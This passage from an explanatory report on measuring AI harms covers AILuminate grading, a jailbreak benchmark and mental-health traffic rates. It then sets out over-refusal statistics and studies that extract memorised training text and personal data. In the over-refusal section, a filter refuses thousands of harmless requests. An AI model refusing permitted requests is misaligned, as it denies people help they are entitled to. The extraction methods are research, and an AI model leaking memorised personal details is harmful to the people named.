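A large weight on rare events also makes the total less certain. Five severe harms in 10,000 replies are compatible with a true rate of about 2 to 12 per 10,000 by the Wilson method. With a weight of 50, system B's total could therefore be from about 100 to 600, and a larger sample might show that it is no worse than A.

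### AILuminate's grades

AILuminate reports grades from Poor to Excellent instead of a pass or fail. Its official test has 12,000 secret prompts, 1,000 for each category. Contractors wrote them to imitate users who have malicious intentions or a vulnerability. Some of these users ask for harmful content directly, and others try a simple excuse, such as claiming to be an AI-safety researcher. Several language models together judge whether each reply violates the policy. MLCommons keeps the details of these graders secret because a developer could use the same graders to filter its system's replies and get a perfect score.

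A system's score is the percentage of its replies that the graders label as violations. Every grade except the top one depends on the ratio of this score to a reference score. MLCommons finds the two best-scoring openly available models with fewer than 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and uses the worse of their scores as the reference. The last column of the table gives the grade boundaries from MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, a related test that uses the same grades. These boundaries imply a reference score of about 15.4%.

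| Grade | Rule | Violating replies, with a 15.4% reference |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | No more than 0.1% of replies | Up to 0.1% |
| Very Good | Up to half the reference score | 0.1% to 7.7% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference score | 7.7% to 23.1% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference score | 23.1% to 46.3% |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference score | Above 46.3% |

A system graded "Good" could give violating replies to more than a fifth of the prompts, which readers could not tell from the grade alone. Ordinary users would see a far lower rate, because every test prompt is an attempt to get harmful content. A system's grade can also change even if the system stays the same. For example, if the reference score is 3%, a system that scores 1.4% is graded "Very Good". If small open models improve and the reference falls to 1%, the same system drops to "Good". Ghosh and colleagues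 intend the standard to rise in this way.

Ghosh and colleagues designed the graders to miss as few violations as possible, so the graders wrongly flag many acceptable replies. They also wrongly flag the reference system's replies, which Ghosh and colleagues argue substantially reduces the effect on grades. But these false flags can still make systems look more alike. If the graders caught every violation and also flagged 5% of acceptable replies, a system with a true rate of 1% would score about 6%, and a reference with a true rate of 3% would score about 8%. The ratio would be 0.76 instead of 0.33, and a system that should be graded Very Good would be graded Good. No system could be graded Excellent, because wrongly flagged replies alone would put it over 0.1%.

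MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists grades for 15 named systems. None is Excellent, four are Very Good (including Claude 3.5 Sonnet), eight are Good (including GPT-4o), two are Fair and one is Poor. The two Fair systems, both from the French company Mistral, also appear in versions that moderate the model's output, and these are Good. A grade therefore applies to a model together with its filters, and a company that downloads the model without them can't rely on that grade. The systems date from 2024, so the grades are weak evidence about current products.

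MLCommons has since extended the benchmark, which is still at version 1.0 for ordinary safety. According to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, it now covers English, French and Chinese, and the wider family of tests has covered 109 models. The newest release, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (October 2026), tests language models and models that also take images against deliberate attacks. In version 0.5, 35 of 39 unnamed systems got a lower grade under attack than on ordinary prompts, and none got better than Good. MLCommons warned that the graders in that version made too many errors for high-stakes decisions.

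### Harm rates in real traffic

Ghosh and colleagues thought users' privacy made it almost impossible to use real conversations for their benchmark, so most figures for real traffic come from the companies that run the chatbots.

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how often ChatGPT's users show signs of serious distress.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
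|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025). The percentages therefore correspond to at least 560,000 people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some people may be in both groups. The share of users is larger than the share of messages because one message is enough to count a user, even if their other messages are about something else. For suicide, the figure for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

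These numbers describe the users' condition, and ChatGPT may have responded well to most of those users. OpenAI published only relative changes in the quality of the replies. It estimated that an update to GPT-5 reduced replies that fell short of its guidelines by 65% in conversations about mental health and suicide, and by about 80% in those about emotional reliance. A 65% reduction could mean that the share of bad replies fell from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%, and the number of people who still get a bad reply would be very different in the two cases.

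OpenAI also had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from the new GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable in 71% to 77% of cases, so even experts often disagree about what counts as a harm in these conversations.

Rare events are also hard to count because false alarms can outnumber real cases. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages, or 100 in a million, show signs of psychosis or mania. In a million messages, a detector that finds 90% of these and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others would flag 90 real cases and about 1,000 false ones. Counting every flag as a real case would give about eleven times the true rate. A stricter detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss more people in distress. OpenAI describes this trade-off and warns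 that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

OpenAI's more recent forecasts for new models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, give absolute rates of bad replies. But the new model rewrites only the last reply in each past conversation, so the forecasts can miss harms that build up over a long conversation with it.

### When a test finds no harm

Even when a test finds no bad replies, the true rate may be above zero. The highest rate $p$ that the test leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one at which $n$ independent replies would have only a 5% chance of all being clean:

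$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If all 3,000 replies in a test are clean, the 95% upper limit on the rate of bad replies is about 0.1%. The Wilson interval puts the limit at 0.13%, mainly because it also allows for error in the other direction. In a product with a million uses a day, a rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 bad replies daily. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't rule out 1,000. To show that the rate is below one in a million, a tester would need about three million clean replies.

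This limit affects AILuminate's grades for single categories. Each category has 1,000 prompts, so a system earns an Excellent with no more than one violation. But even if it has none, its true violation rate on prompts of that kind could be as high as 0.3%, three times the 0.1% allowed for the grade.

Jones and colleagues found a way to learn more from a test that produces no harmful output. Their method uses each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the query will produce the harmful output, which can be tiny but is rarely zero. The highest probability tends to rise as the test includes more queries, and testers can use the pattern of this rise to estimate the highest probability among the far larger number of queries in real use. The same method estimates the share of queries whose probability will exceed some threshold, even when no query in the test does.

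Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts for specific harmful outputs and found that the forecasts could predict this share effectively. Fitting a standard curve, the log-normal, to the probabilities gave much worse results. The curve underestimated the highest probabilities only moderately, but so few queries come near the threshold that this error made the predicted number of dangerous queries far too low.

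The forecasts require access to the model's probabilities, which its developer has but an outside tester often does not. They also assume that the test queries resemble what users will send. If a new trick for getting harmful replies spreads online after release, the queries change and the forecasts no longer apply.

### Over-refusal

A chatbot that refuses every request would score Excellent on AILuminate, because every prompt asks for something harmful and refusals never count as violations. MLCommons discourages developers from training a system to avoid the tested topics and may exclude those that do. But the score does not measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, so that needs a separate test. XSTest, for example, includes safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process.

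Stanford's HELM Safety includes over-refusal by averaging results from XSTest with those from tests of social bias, harassment and other harms. Most models from 2024 and 2025 have a mean score between 0.90 and 0.98, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which suggests that the tests may no longer be precise enough to separate the leading models. The mean also doesn't show which kind of mistake a model makes. A model that refuses some safe questions and one that answers some dangerous ones could both score 0.95.

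Reporting harm and over-refusal separately shows the trade-off between them. Suppose a developer adds a stricter filter to its chatbot. Harmful replies fall from 1% to 0.5% of harmful requests, and refusals rise from 2% to 20% of harmless requests that sound dangerous. If a million ordinary requests include 1,000 harmful ones and 10,000 that only sound dangerous, the filter prevents 5 harmful replies and causes 1,800 more wrong refusals, or 360 for each harmful reply it prevents. That trade-off might be reasonable for keeping instructions for a nerve agent from someone who could use them, but not for avoiding a crude joke. If some of the refused users are asking for help with suicidal thoughts, the refusals may themselves do serious harm.

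## Measuring whether a model has memorised training text

A chatbot can do harm with true and inoffensive text if the text belongs to someone else, for example by reproducing a chapter of a novel from its training data. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorisation from extraction, which people often confuse. Memorised text is stored in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Extraction happens when a prompt gets the model to reproduce that text in its output, so a model can hold memorised text that nobody manages to extract.

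The difference matters in copyright law. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) explains that if the weights contain a legal copy of a book, downloading the model makes another copy, even if nobody asks it for the book. In 2025 a German court found that ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics, while a British court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself a copy of the photographs at issue.

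### The standard test and its graded version

To test for memorisation, researchers give the model the beginning of a passage from its training data and check whether it produces the rest. They usually use 50 tokens for the prompt and 50 for the ending (about 37 words each). Most studies use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token, so the result for each passage is a yes or a no. The result can be a no because the model ranked just one of the correct tokens second, as happened with a Pythia passage that Hayes and colleagues examined.

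The graded version uses the probability of the whole ending, which was 16.2% for the Pythia passage. If the ending consists of tokens $z_1$ to $z_{50}$, that probability is

$$p_z = \prod_{t=1}^{50} P(z_t \mid \text{prompt}, z_1, \dots, z_{t-1})$$

Researchers can calculate how likely a model is to reproduce the ending of a passage without generating any text. They feed the model the true passage, read off the probability it gave each token of the ending, and multiply those probabilities. Small differences per token compound quickly. A 50-token ending has a 61% chance if each token has a probability of 99%, but only a 0.5% chance if each has a probability of 90%.

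Hayes and colleagues turn this into a measure with two settings. A passage is "(*n*, *p*)-discoverably extractable" if the model would produce its exact ending at least once in *n* independent tries with a probability of at least *p*. Solving the at-least-once formula for the number of tries gives

$$n \ge \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-p_z)}$$

If a model has a 1% chance of producing a passage on each try, the passage has an even chance of appearing at least once in 69 tries and a 95% chance in 299.

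They applied the measure to 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron, which were in the training data of the Pythia models. With greedy decoding, the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model reproduced 1.3% of the endings. With random sampling and unlimited tries, it could reproduce up to 9.04%. The maximum is well below 100% because the sampling rule allowed only the 40 most likely tokens at each step, so the model could not produce an ending that contained a less likely token. But greedy decoding can also overstate the risk. If extraction must be nearly certain (*p* = 0.999), the sampled rate stays below 1.3% until the user has had about 169 tries.

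The choice of measure can reverse a comparison between models. Greedy decoding extracted more training text from Pythia 1B than from GPT-Neo 1.3B, a model of similar size trained on the same data, but GPT-Neo was riskier by the graded measure at every number of tries.

### Why reproducing training text is not enough

To check that the model wasn't just completing predictable text, Hayes and colleagues repeated their measurement on 10,000 emails the model had never seen, from a dataset for testing spam filters. With *p* at 0.9 and 500,000 tries, the model could produce 0.3% of the unseen emails and 4.4% of the Enron ones. This suggests most of the extracted Enron emails were memorised, but one set of emails may have been more predictable than the other.

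Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* that a claim of memorisation is valid only with a matched comparison, meaning the same test on comparable text that was not in the training data. To illustrate this, they ran a deliberately flawed test, giving a chatbot version of the model OLMo 2 32B a passage and asking it to repeat the passage word for word. It succeeded with 70.1% of 3,000 training passages, which on its own could be mistaken for massive extraction, but also with 70.6% of 3,000 passages it had never seen, because it was copying the prompt.

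A more serious method can fail in the same way. Some researchers use software to search for any string of tokens that makes a model produce a target sentence, and call the sentence memorised if the string is shorter. Using a slightly relaxed version of this rule, Cooper and colleagues found a 14-token prompt for a famous 17-token line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They then found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model they were testing, Llama 2 13B, was trained. Passing this test therefore doesn't show that the model memorised the Gretzky line, though it may well have.

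### The calibrated test, step by step

Cooper and colleagues use the matched comparison to set a cut-off. They select candidate passages to test and, in the same way, control passages that the model can't have seen. For a test of OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia, they drew 5,000 candidates from entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, when the model's training data ends, and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024. The training data is public, so they knew the candidates were in it.

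Before looking at any scores, the tester fixes the model, the prompts, the sampling rule and an acceptable false-positive rate, which is the chance of wrongly labelling an unseen passage as memorised. The tester then scores each control by the probability the model assigns to its ending, and ranks the scores. With 5,000 controls and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the cut-off is the fifth-highest control score, and a candidate counts as memorised only if it scores higher.

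This works because an unseen candidate that resembled the controls in every other way would be equally likely to take any of the 5,001 places in the combined ranking. It would come in the top five with a probability of 5/5,001, or just under 0.1%. In general, for $N$ controls, the tester calculates

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls scoring at least as high as the candidate}}{N+1}$$

and calls the candidate memorised if $\hat p$ is no higher than the chosen rate. A candidate matched or beaten by two controls has a value of 3/5,001, or 0.06%, and passes. One matched or beaten by nine has a value of 0.2% and fails. The value can't go below 1/5,001, so a standard stricter than about 0.02% needs more controls.

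When the model is asked to repeat a passage, the controls score as high as the candidates. The same calculation then raises the cut-off, so the test does not classify the candidates as memorised.

The false-positive rate applies to each candidate separately, so testing 5,000 unseen passages should produce about five false positives. The rate also depends on how well the controls match the candidates. If the controls are less predictable than the candidates for reasons other than memorisation, the cut-off will be too low and the false-positive rate will be higher than stated. If some controls contain training text, the cut-off will be too high. Cooper and colleagues found that 12 of their 5,000 controls included older text, since new Wikipedia entries can reuse it. Removing these 12 raised the measured rate of memorisation from 0.44% to 3.06% at the strictest setting.

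### What the test found on Wikipedia

Cooper and colleagues tested endings of two lengths, each after a 50-token prompt. These results include the 12 contaminated controls.

| OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia | 10-token endings | 50-token endings |
|---|---|---|
| Training passages reproduced (greedy decoding) | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive floor | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Cut-off for the graded score, at a 0.1% false-positive rate | 95% | 0.0009% |
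| Training passages above that cut-off, minus the false-positive rate | 1.06% | 2.64% |

The false-positive floor is the rate at which the same test flags text that the model can't have memorised. For 10-token endings, it is about a quarter of the rate for training passages, so a study without controls would have overstated memorisation. For 50-token endings, the floor comes from a single control passage that the model reproduced, and that passage contained older text.

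In the lower half of the table, which uses the graded score, longer endings reveal more memorisation even though the model reproduces them less often. Many unseen 10-token endings are so predictable that a training passage has to score above 95% to stand out from them. At 50 tokens, hardly any unseen endings are predictable, so a training passage stands out with a score of nine in a million.

Researchers also disagree about whether short matches show that a model has memorised a copyrighted book. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported that models given extra training on novels could reproduce up to 85–90% of some other books. It counted every run of five or more words that a model's output shared with the book, pooling matches from 100 outputs for each excerpt. Cooper, who also led the work on the calibrated test, objects that five words are too few to rule out coincidence. The prompts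 were detailed summaries of the excerpts, so a model could have rebuilt short phrases from words in the summary.

The study did not repeat the measurement on books published after the models' training, but it did include a control in which GPT-4o had extra training on synthetic stories instead of real novels. That version still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*, which the study described as near-zero extraction. If 19.4% counts as near zero, a headline figure on the same scale is hard to interpret. However, the study also found passages of up to about 460 words copied without a break, which Cooper accepts as genuine extraction. The models had therefore memorised parts of some books, but the five-word measure can't show how much.

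### How much of a book is memorised, and how much can come out

A single book provides no population to sample, so Cooper and colleagues tested the whole text in overlapping 50-token stretches. They took four books from the training data of Meta's openly available model Llama 3.1 70B and matched each with a newer book by the same author as a control. The control for Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code*, for example, was his 2025 novel *The Secret of Secrets*. They removed any high-scoring control passages that quoted older work, such as lines from Edgar Allan Poe in a prequel to *The Hunger Games*. The cut-off was the highest score among the remaining control passages, rounded up to the next power of ten.

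| Book | Cut-off | Share memorised | Share with a cut-off 100,000 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | 10⁻²⁴ | almost none | almost none |

Though small, these cut-offs are high for one particular sequence of 50 tokens. A score of 10⁻²¹ means that the model gave each correct token an average probability of about 38%. Picking tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would produce the same sequence with a probability of 10⁻²⁵⁰. The relevant measure is how much likelier the training text is than comparable unseen prose, so the objection that a model will eventually produce any text does not apply.

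One control book isn't enough to estimate a false-positive rate, and a different book might have led to a different cut-off. But the last column shows that most of the result holds with a much stricter cut-off.

Most of this memorised text cannot realistically be extracted by sampling. For a 95% chance of producing a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹, someone would need about 3 × 10²¹ tries, which at 1,000 tries a second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling a passage "extractably memorised" only if it passes the matched comparison and the model would almost certainly produce it within a realistic number of queries. Their illustrative limit is 100,000 queries, at which a 95% chance requires a probability of about 0.003% per query. By this standard, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* can be extracted word for word, or 18.7% if up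 to five tokens in each passage may differ. More than half of the book is memorised but not realistically extractable.

The 12.3% figure is based on 100,000 queries for each passage, each prompted with the 50 tokens that come before that passage in the book, so it doesn't measure how much a reader without the book could get by asking for it. The figure also depends on the method. A search that follows many likely continuations at once recovered 10.4% of the book with about as much computation as 20 samples per passage, including some text that random sampling would not reach in 100,000 tries.

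Other books are much easier to extract. Cooper describes earlier work that extracted the whole of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from the same model, nearly word for word.

### What raises memorisation

*On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) summarises earlier findings that measured memorisation increases with the size of the model, the number of times a text appears in the training data and the length of the prompt. A longer prompt makes stored text easier to extract but doesn't change what the model has stored.

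On the Enron emails, greedy decoding extracted 0.76% of endings from Pythia 1B, 1.3% from the 2.8B version and 3.07% from the 12B version. Part of this increase could arise because larger models are better at predicting even text they have never seen. The calibrated test allows for this, because a model that predicts better also gives the controls higher scores. Cooper and colleagues ran the test on three sizes of OLMo 2, using the cleaned controls and a sampling rule that allows every token. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the memorisation rates were 2.74% for the 7B model, 3.68% for 13B and 3.70% for 32B, with the last two too close to separate. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the rates were 7.6%, 9.1% and 11.4%, and each increase was clear.

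Hayes and colleagues found that, among phone numbers that occur several times in Pythia's training data, the extraction rate rose with the number of copies. Repetition might also explain some of the differences between the four books, since people quote *The Da Vinci Code* and *The Hunger Games* online far more than *Killer Instinct*. But a model can memorise a text that appears only once. Al Sahili and colleagues tested GPT-Neo 1.3B on 1,000 passages that each occur once in its training data. They generated 20 possible endings for each passage and picked the most likely one, which matched the original exactly for about half of the passages. These passages come from a benchmark designed for extraction research, so the rate for ordinary text may be very different.

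### Does extraction prove memorisation?

Some researchers doubt that a model's ability to reproduce a text shows it was trained on that text. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models from scratch and collected 50-token passages that the model could complete exactly when given the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of those passages from the training data and trained a new model on the rest. The new model still completed about 40% of the passages exactly.

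Liu and colleagues found that many of the passages the model could still complete had near-duplicates that the deletion had missed, or fragments that survived elsewhere in the data. Others were easy to predict, such as sequences of numbers. When they also deleted text that only partly overlapped with the passages, the share the model could still complete fell to about 1%. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with another model, OLMo-2-1B, and found that many of the passages it could complete were software licences and other boilerplate. Such text tends to exist in many slightly different versions, so deleting one version leaves many others for the model to learn from.

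Cooper and colleagues reply that a model trained on a near-duplicate has seen the content, so completing the passage is a sign of memorisation, not a counterexample. They add that the failure of one extraction test is irrelevant to a claim based on a different test with a proper baseline. The fall from 40% to 1% supports their first point. The predictable passages support the second, because a matched comparison is designed to screen them out. Liu and colleagues' test had no such baseline, and it used endings of only 25 tokens, half the usual length.

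But Liu and colleagues mainly criticised how researchers decide whether a text was "in" the training data, usually by looking for overlapping strings of words. In a second experiment, they built training data that shared no long string with a chosen text but still taught a model to complete it. Extraction can therefore show that a model learned the content of a passage without showing which document the content came from. This could matter a great deal to a newspaper suing over an article that other websites have copied.

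### When extraction fails

A passage that a model fails to reproduce may still have been in its training data, because models don't memorise everything they train on. The model may also have memorised the passage but need a different prompt or sampling rule to reproduce it. The calibrated test limits false positives but not the number of memorised passages it misses, so its rates are lower bounds.

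Adding text before a prompt can change whether a passage counts as memorised. Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, tested three models on 50,000 passages of web text, first with the usual prompt alone and then with an unrelated or loosely related document in front of it. They counted a 32-token ending as extractable if the model gave it a probability above about one in nine million. The extra document more often prevented extraction than enabled it. Nearly all the changes involved passages close to the cut-off, and longer prompts led to fewer changes. Since the cut-off was a fixed probability, some of the newly extractable passages may just have been predictable rather than memorised.

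Training a model to behave as a chatbot can also hide what it has memorised. Cooper notes that chatbots rarely reproduce training text under the standard test. But when researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service, it reproduced pieces of *New York Times* articles from its original training.

For some texts, a tester can't set up a good comparison. The Sherlock Holmes stories are almost certainly in every large model's training data, and there are no new ones by Arthur Conan Doyle to use as a control. Cooper and colleagues suggest using recent mysteries by other writers or general English prose instead, and disclosing the substitution. The test then shows only that the stories are more predictable to the model than the substitute text, and some of the difference could be due to Conan Doyle's style.

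## Measuring memorised personal data

A phone number or an email address is only a few tokens long, and short strings usually give weak evidence of memorisation because many are predictable. But personal details vary widely in predictability. Anyone who knows that Maria Rossi works for a firm that uses example.com could probably guess her work email address in a few tries, while the chance of guessing nine random digits in one try is one in a billion. A tester therefore needs a separate baseline for each kind of detail.

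The baseline also depends on the prompt. If the prompt includes a company's fax number, and the phone number differs only in the last digit, a model that copies the other digits and picks the last one at random will be right about one time in ten.

### Memorised, inferred or invented

Suppose a chatbot gives Maria Rossi's private email address as maria.rossi@gmail.com. It may have memorised the address from a web page, or inferred it from her name, since many addresses follow that pattern. It may also have invented an address that doesn't exist or belongs to a different Maria Rossi.

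Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, distinguish memorisation from inference, in which a model derives a personal detail from context. They also distinguish all the addresses and phone numbers a model produces from the "verified" ones, which appear in its training data. Verification rules out most invented details, but a correct guess also counts as verified. To tell memorisation from guessing, a tester has to remove the clues from the prompt or run a matched comparison on people who don't appear in the training data.

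Deleting someone's data from the training set prevents memorisation but not inference. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) cites research in which large models predicted traits such as location, gender and income from people's Reddit posts with up to 85% accuracy. An invented detail is a falsehood, although an invented phone number can still cause trouble for whoever has that number.

### Prompting with the original text

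The most direct test prompts a model with the text that immediately preceded a personal detail in its training data and checks whether the model continues with that detail. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) did this with 483 hand-checked details from the Pile, the public training data of the Pythia models, using prompts of up to 80 tokens and greedy decoding. Pythia 6.9B reproduced 13.6% of the details exactly, compared with 2.7% for the smallest model they tested. The larger model reproduced 19.6% of email addresses and 14.2% of IP addresses, but only 6 of 142 phone numbers. With so few successes, the true rate for phone numbers could be from about 2% to 9%.

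Software finds phone numbers by their pattern, so it is important to check its matches by hand. Subramani and colleagues estimate that only about 22% of the strings their software labelled as ordinary US phone numbers were real. One false match, 2147483647, looks like a Dallas phone number but is a common limit on whole numbers in computer programs, so a model that reproduces it has not leaked anyone's personal data.

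*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied the (*n*, *p*) measure of Hayes and colleagues to two small diffusion language models. It found no memorised phone numbers, even though the models were more confident on their training emails than on unseen ones.

Subramani and colleagues did not measure how often Pythia would correctly guess details it had never seen. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, suggest that such guesses explain most apparent leaks. They tested three multilingual models on email addresses and phone numbers from the models' public training data, in 32 languages. Given the 100 tokens before each detail, the largest model reproduced 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. They then measured how much of each answer the prompt had already given away:

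$$c = \frac{\text{length of the longest string shared by the prompt and the detail}}{\text{length of the detail}}$$

If the prompt contains a fax number with the same first nine digits as a ten-digit phone number, the overlap $c$ is 0.9. For email addresses, the average overlap was 0.90 when the model succeeded and 0.50 when it failed. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. The model almost never reproduced email addresses with an overlap below 0.5, and it reproduced phone numbers only when the overlap was high. Many of those prompts contained a fax number or a neighbouring extension.

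When overlap is high, the model may have guessed an address from the prompt, but it may also have memorised it. Luo and colleagues found that, at the same level of overlap, the largest model gave similar probabilities to details from its training data and details it had not seen. This suggests that most successes were guesses, though they could still include a few memorised details that don't show up in the average.

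### Asking about a named person

Someone looking for a stranger's phone number is more likely to know the person's name than the exact text of a training document. *Private Memorization Editing* (Ruzzetti, Xompero and colleagues, 2025) notes that prompting a model with the original text extracts more personal details than prompting it with a name.

When Luo and colleagues used prompts based on names, the largest model produced the right email address 0.06% of the time and the right phone number less than 0.01% of the time. About 80% of the correct email addresses were Gmail addresses, mostly made up of the person's name. The few successes with phone numbers were all in Russian, and in each case the person's email address contained the digits of the number.

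Staufer tested biographical facts instead of contact details and found much higher rates. The test covered 15 models and 200 people listed in Wikidata, a public database. Half of these people had a large web presence and half had a small one. For each person, Staufer compared the true occupation, language, birthplace, gender and citizenship with 100 alternatives, using 11 phrasings of each fact. A model passed on a phrasing if it ranked a true value first.

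A model could pass by guessing that someone with a Polish name is Polish. To correct for this, Staufer also scored each value with altered versions of the person's name, such as "Enaj Doe" for "Jane Doe". The final score is higher when the real name makes the value more likely than the altered names do. This correction is probably incomplete, because altering a name can also remove the clues a model would use to guess nationality or gender.

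Llama 3.1 8B averaged 38.8% for the well-known people and 22.4% for the lesser-known people. A model scores higher on this measure if it ranks the truth first consistently across phrasings. If one successful phrasing is enough, the rate for well-known people rises above 80% for every type of fact. This more lenient count may be closer to European regulators' test of whether a model is anonymous, which is based on what someone could extract by reasonably likely means. Even the lesser-known people had Wikidata entries, so the results may not apply to people with almost no public presence.

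### Planted records and the exposure score

A tester who controls the training data can avoid most of these difficulties by adding an invented record, often called a canary, that contains a random secret. The tester then knows how often the secret appeared and how many other values it could have had.

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to a small collection of financial news and trained a model on it. They then calculated the probability that the model gave to each of the billion possible nine-digit endings and ranked them. The exposure of the secret is

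$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |R| - \log_2 (\text{rank})$$

where $|R|$ is the number of possible values. For nine digits, the maximum is $\log_2 10^9$, or about 29.9 bits, which means that the true number ranks first. At rank 1,000 the exposure is about 19.9 bits. Someone guessing in the model's order would then reach the number on the thousandth try, while someone guessing at random would need about 500 million tries on average. Each additional bit halves the number of guesses. A model that had learned nothing would be as likely to rank the number in the bottom half as in the top half, so its median exposure would be 1.

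The planted number ranked first, and the model assigned it about 15 times the probability of the runner-up. Yet greedy decoding would not have found it, because the most likely first digit was 0 and the number starts with 2. Exposure is based on rank, so it does not show the probability that a model will output the secret. It also depends on the number of possible values. The maximum for a four-digit code is 13.3 bits, so a score of 13 is nearly the worst possible result for such a code. With the same score for a nine-digit number, an attacker would still have more than 100,000 candidates to try.

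Carlini and colleagues also tested Google's Smart Compose, which suggests endings for sentences in emails. Random phrases that appeared once or a few times in its billions of training sequences had negligible exposure. Even a phrase repeated 10,000 times reached only about 10 bits, which ranks it in the top thousandth of possible phrases but far from first.

#### Why planted records can mislead

In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, OpenAI researchers Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) found that the score depends heavily on how the tester plants the secret. They fine-tuned existing models, giving them extra training on tasks including sorting bank customers' messages by topic. Some training examples also required the model to end its answer with a four-digit code. In one version of the experiment, the customer's message included the code, and in another, the code was blacked out.

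When the training messages showed the code, the model learned to copy it. After 64 repetitions, the median exposure was still below 1.2 bits in tests that hid the code. When the researchers put a different code in the message, the model always copied the new one. When the training messages hid the code, the model had to associate it with the customer's name and message, and the median exposure reached the maximum within 16 repetitions. The first model had memorised almost nothing, but it would have shown perfect recall in a test that left the code in the prompt.

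Exposure also depended on when the planted codes appeared in training and how often other codes were repeated. With a constant learning rate (the size of the adjustments made during training), codes that appeared eight times had a median exposure of 3.7 bits if they came early and the maximum of 13.3 if they came late. With a learning rate that shrank over time, early codes scored higher than late ones, which scored only 1.3. Codes that appeared four times scored 3.4 when all the planted codes were equally frequent, but reached the maximum when the training data also contained codes repeated more often. A low score for one set of planted codes is therefore weak evidence that a real customer's details are safe.

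#### Invented biographies in Hubble

In *HUBBLE*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to a model's original training on web text. They planted invented biographies with nine details, including a birthplace, university, birthday and email address, and randomly assigned each one to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The largest models have 8 billion parameters and were trained on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens.

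With 16 copies of each biography in the training data, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller dataset supplied missing details with nearly 100% accuracy when the prompt contained most of the other details. Its accuracy was much lower when the prompt contained only the person's name. Training on 500 billion tokens weakened memorisation at the same number of copies, because each biography then made up a smaller share of the data. When the biographies appeared only in the first quarter of training, smaller models no longer retained them by the end.

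Wei and colleagues found that models also memorised details from the biographies when trained on differently worded versions of them. With many copies, the larger model trained on reworded versions did better on prompts that gave only a name than the model trained on identical copies. A test that looks only for exact training text could miss this kind of memorisation.

*HUBBLE* also tested inference from planted conversations. Given a description of someone's interests and ten possible usernames, the best model picked the right username 34% of the time for conversations repeated 64 times, compared with 10% by chance. The models did little better than chance at the reverse task, choosing the right description for a username.

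### Names in fine-tuning data

Organisations often fine-tune models on their own records, which may be far more sensitive than web pages. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 26,306 discharge summaries from a German hospital to write follow-up plans, a task for which the names in the summaries were irrelevant. To test for memorisation, they gave each model the 50 tokens before a name and the name's first letter. They ran the same test on the models before fine-tuning as a baseline for guessing.

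| Model | Names recovered before fine-tuning (distinct names) | After fine-tuning (distinct names) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25 (15) | 91 (15) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40 (22) | 57 (25) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83 (41) | 48 (29) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90 (44) | 70 (36) |

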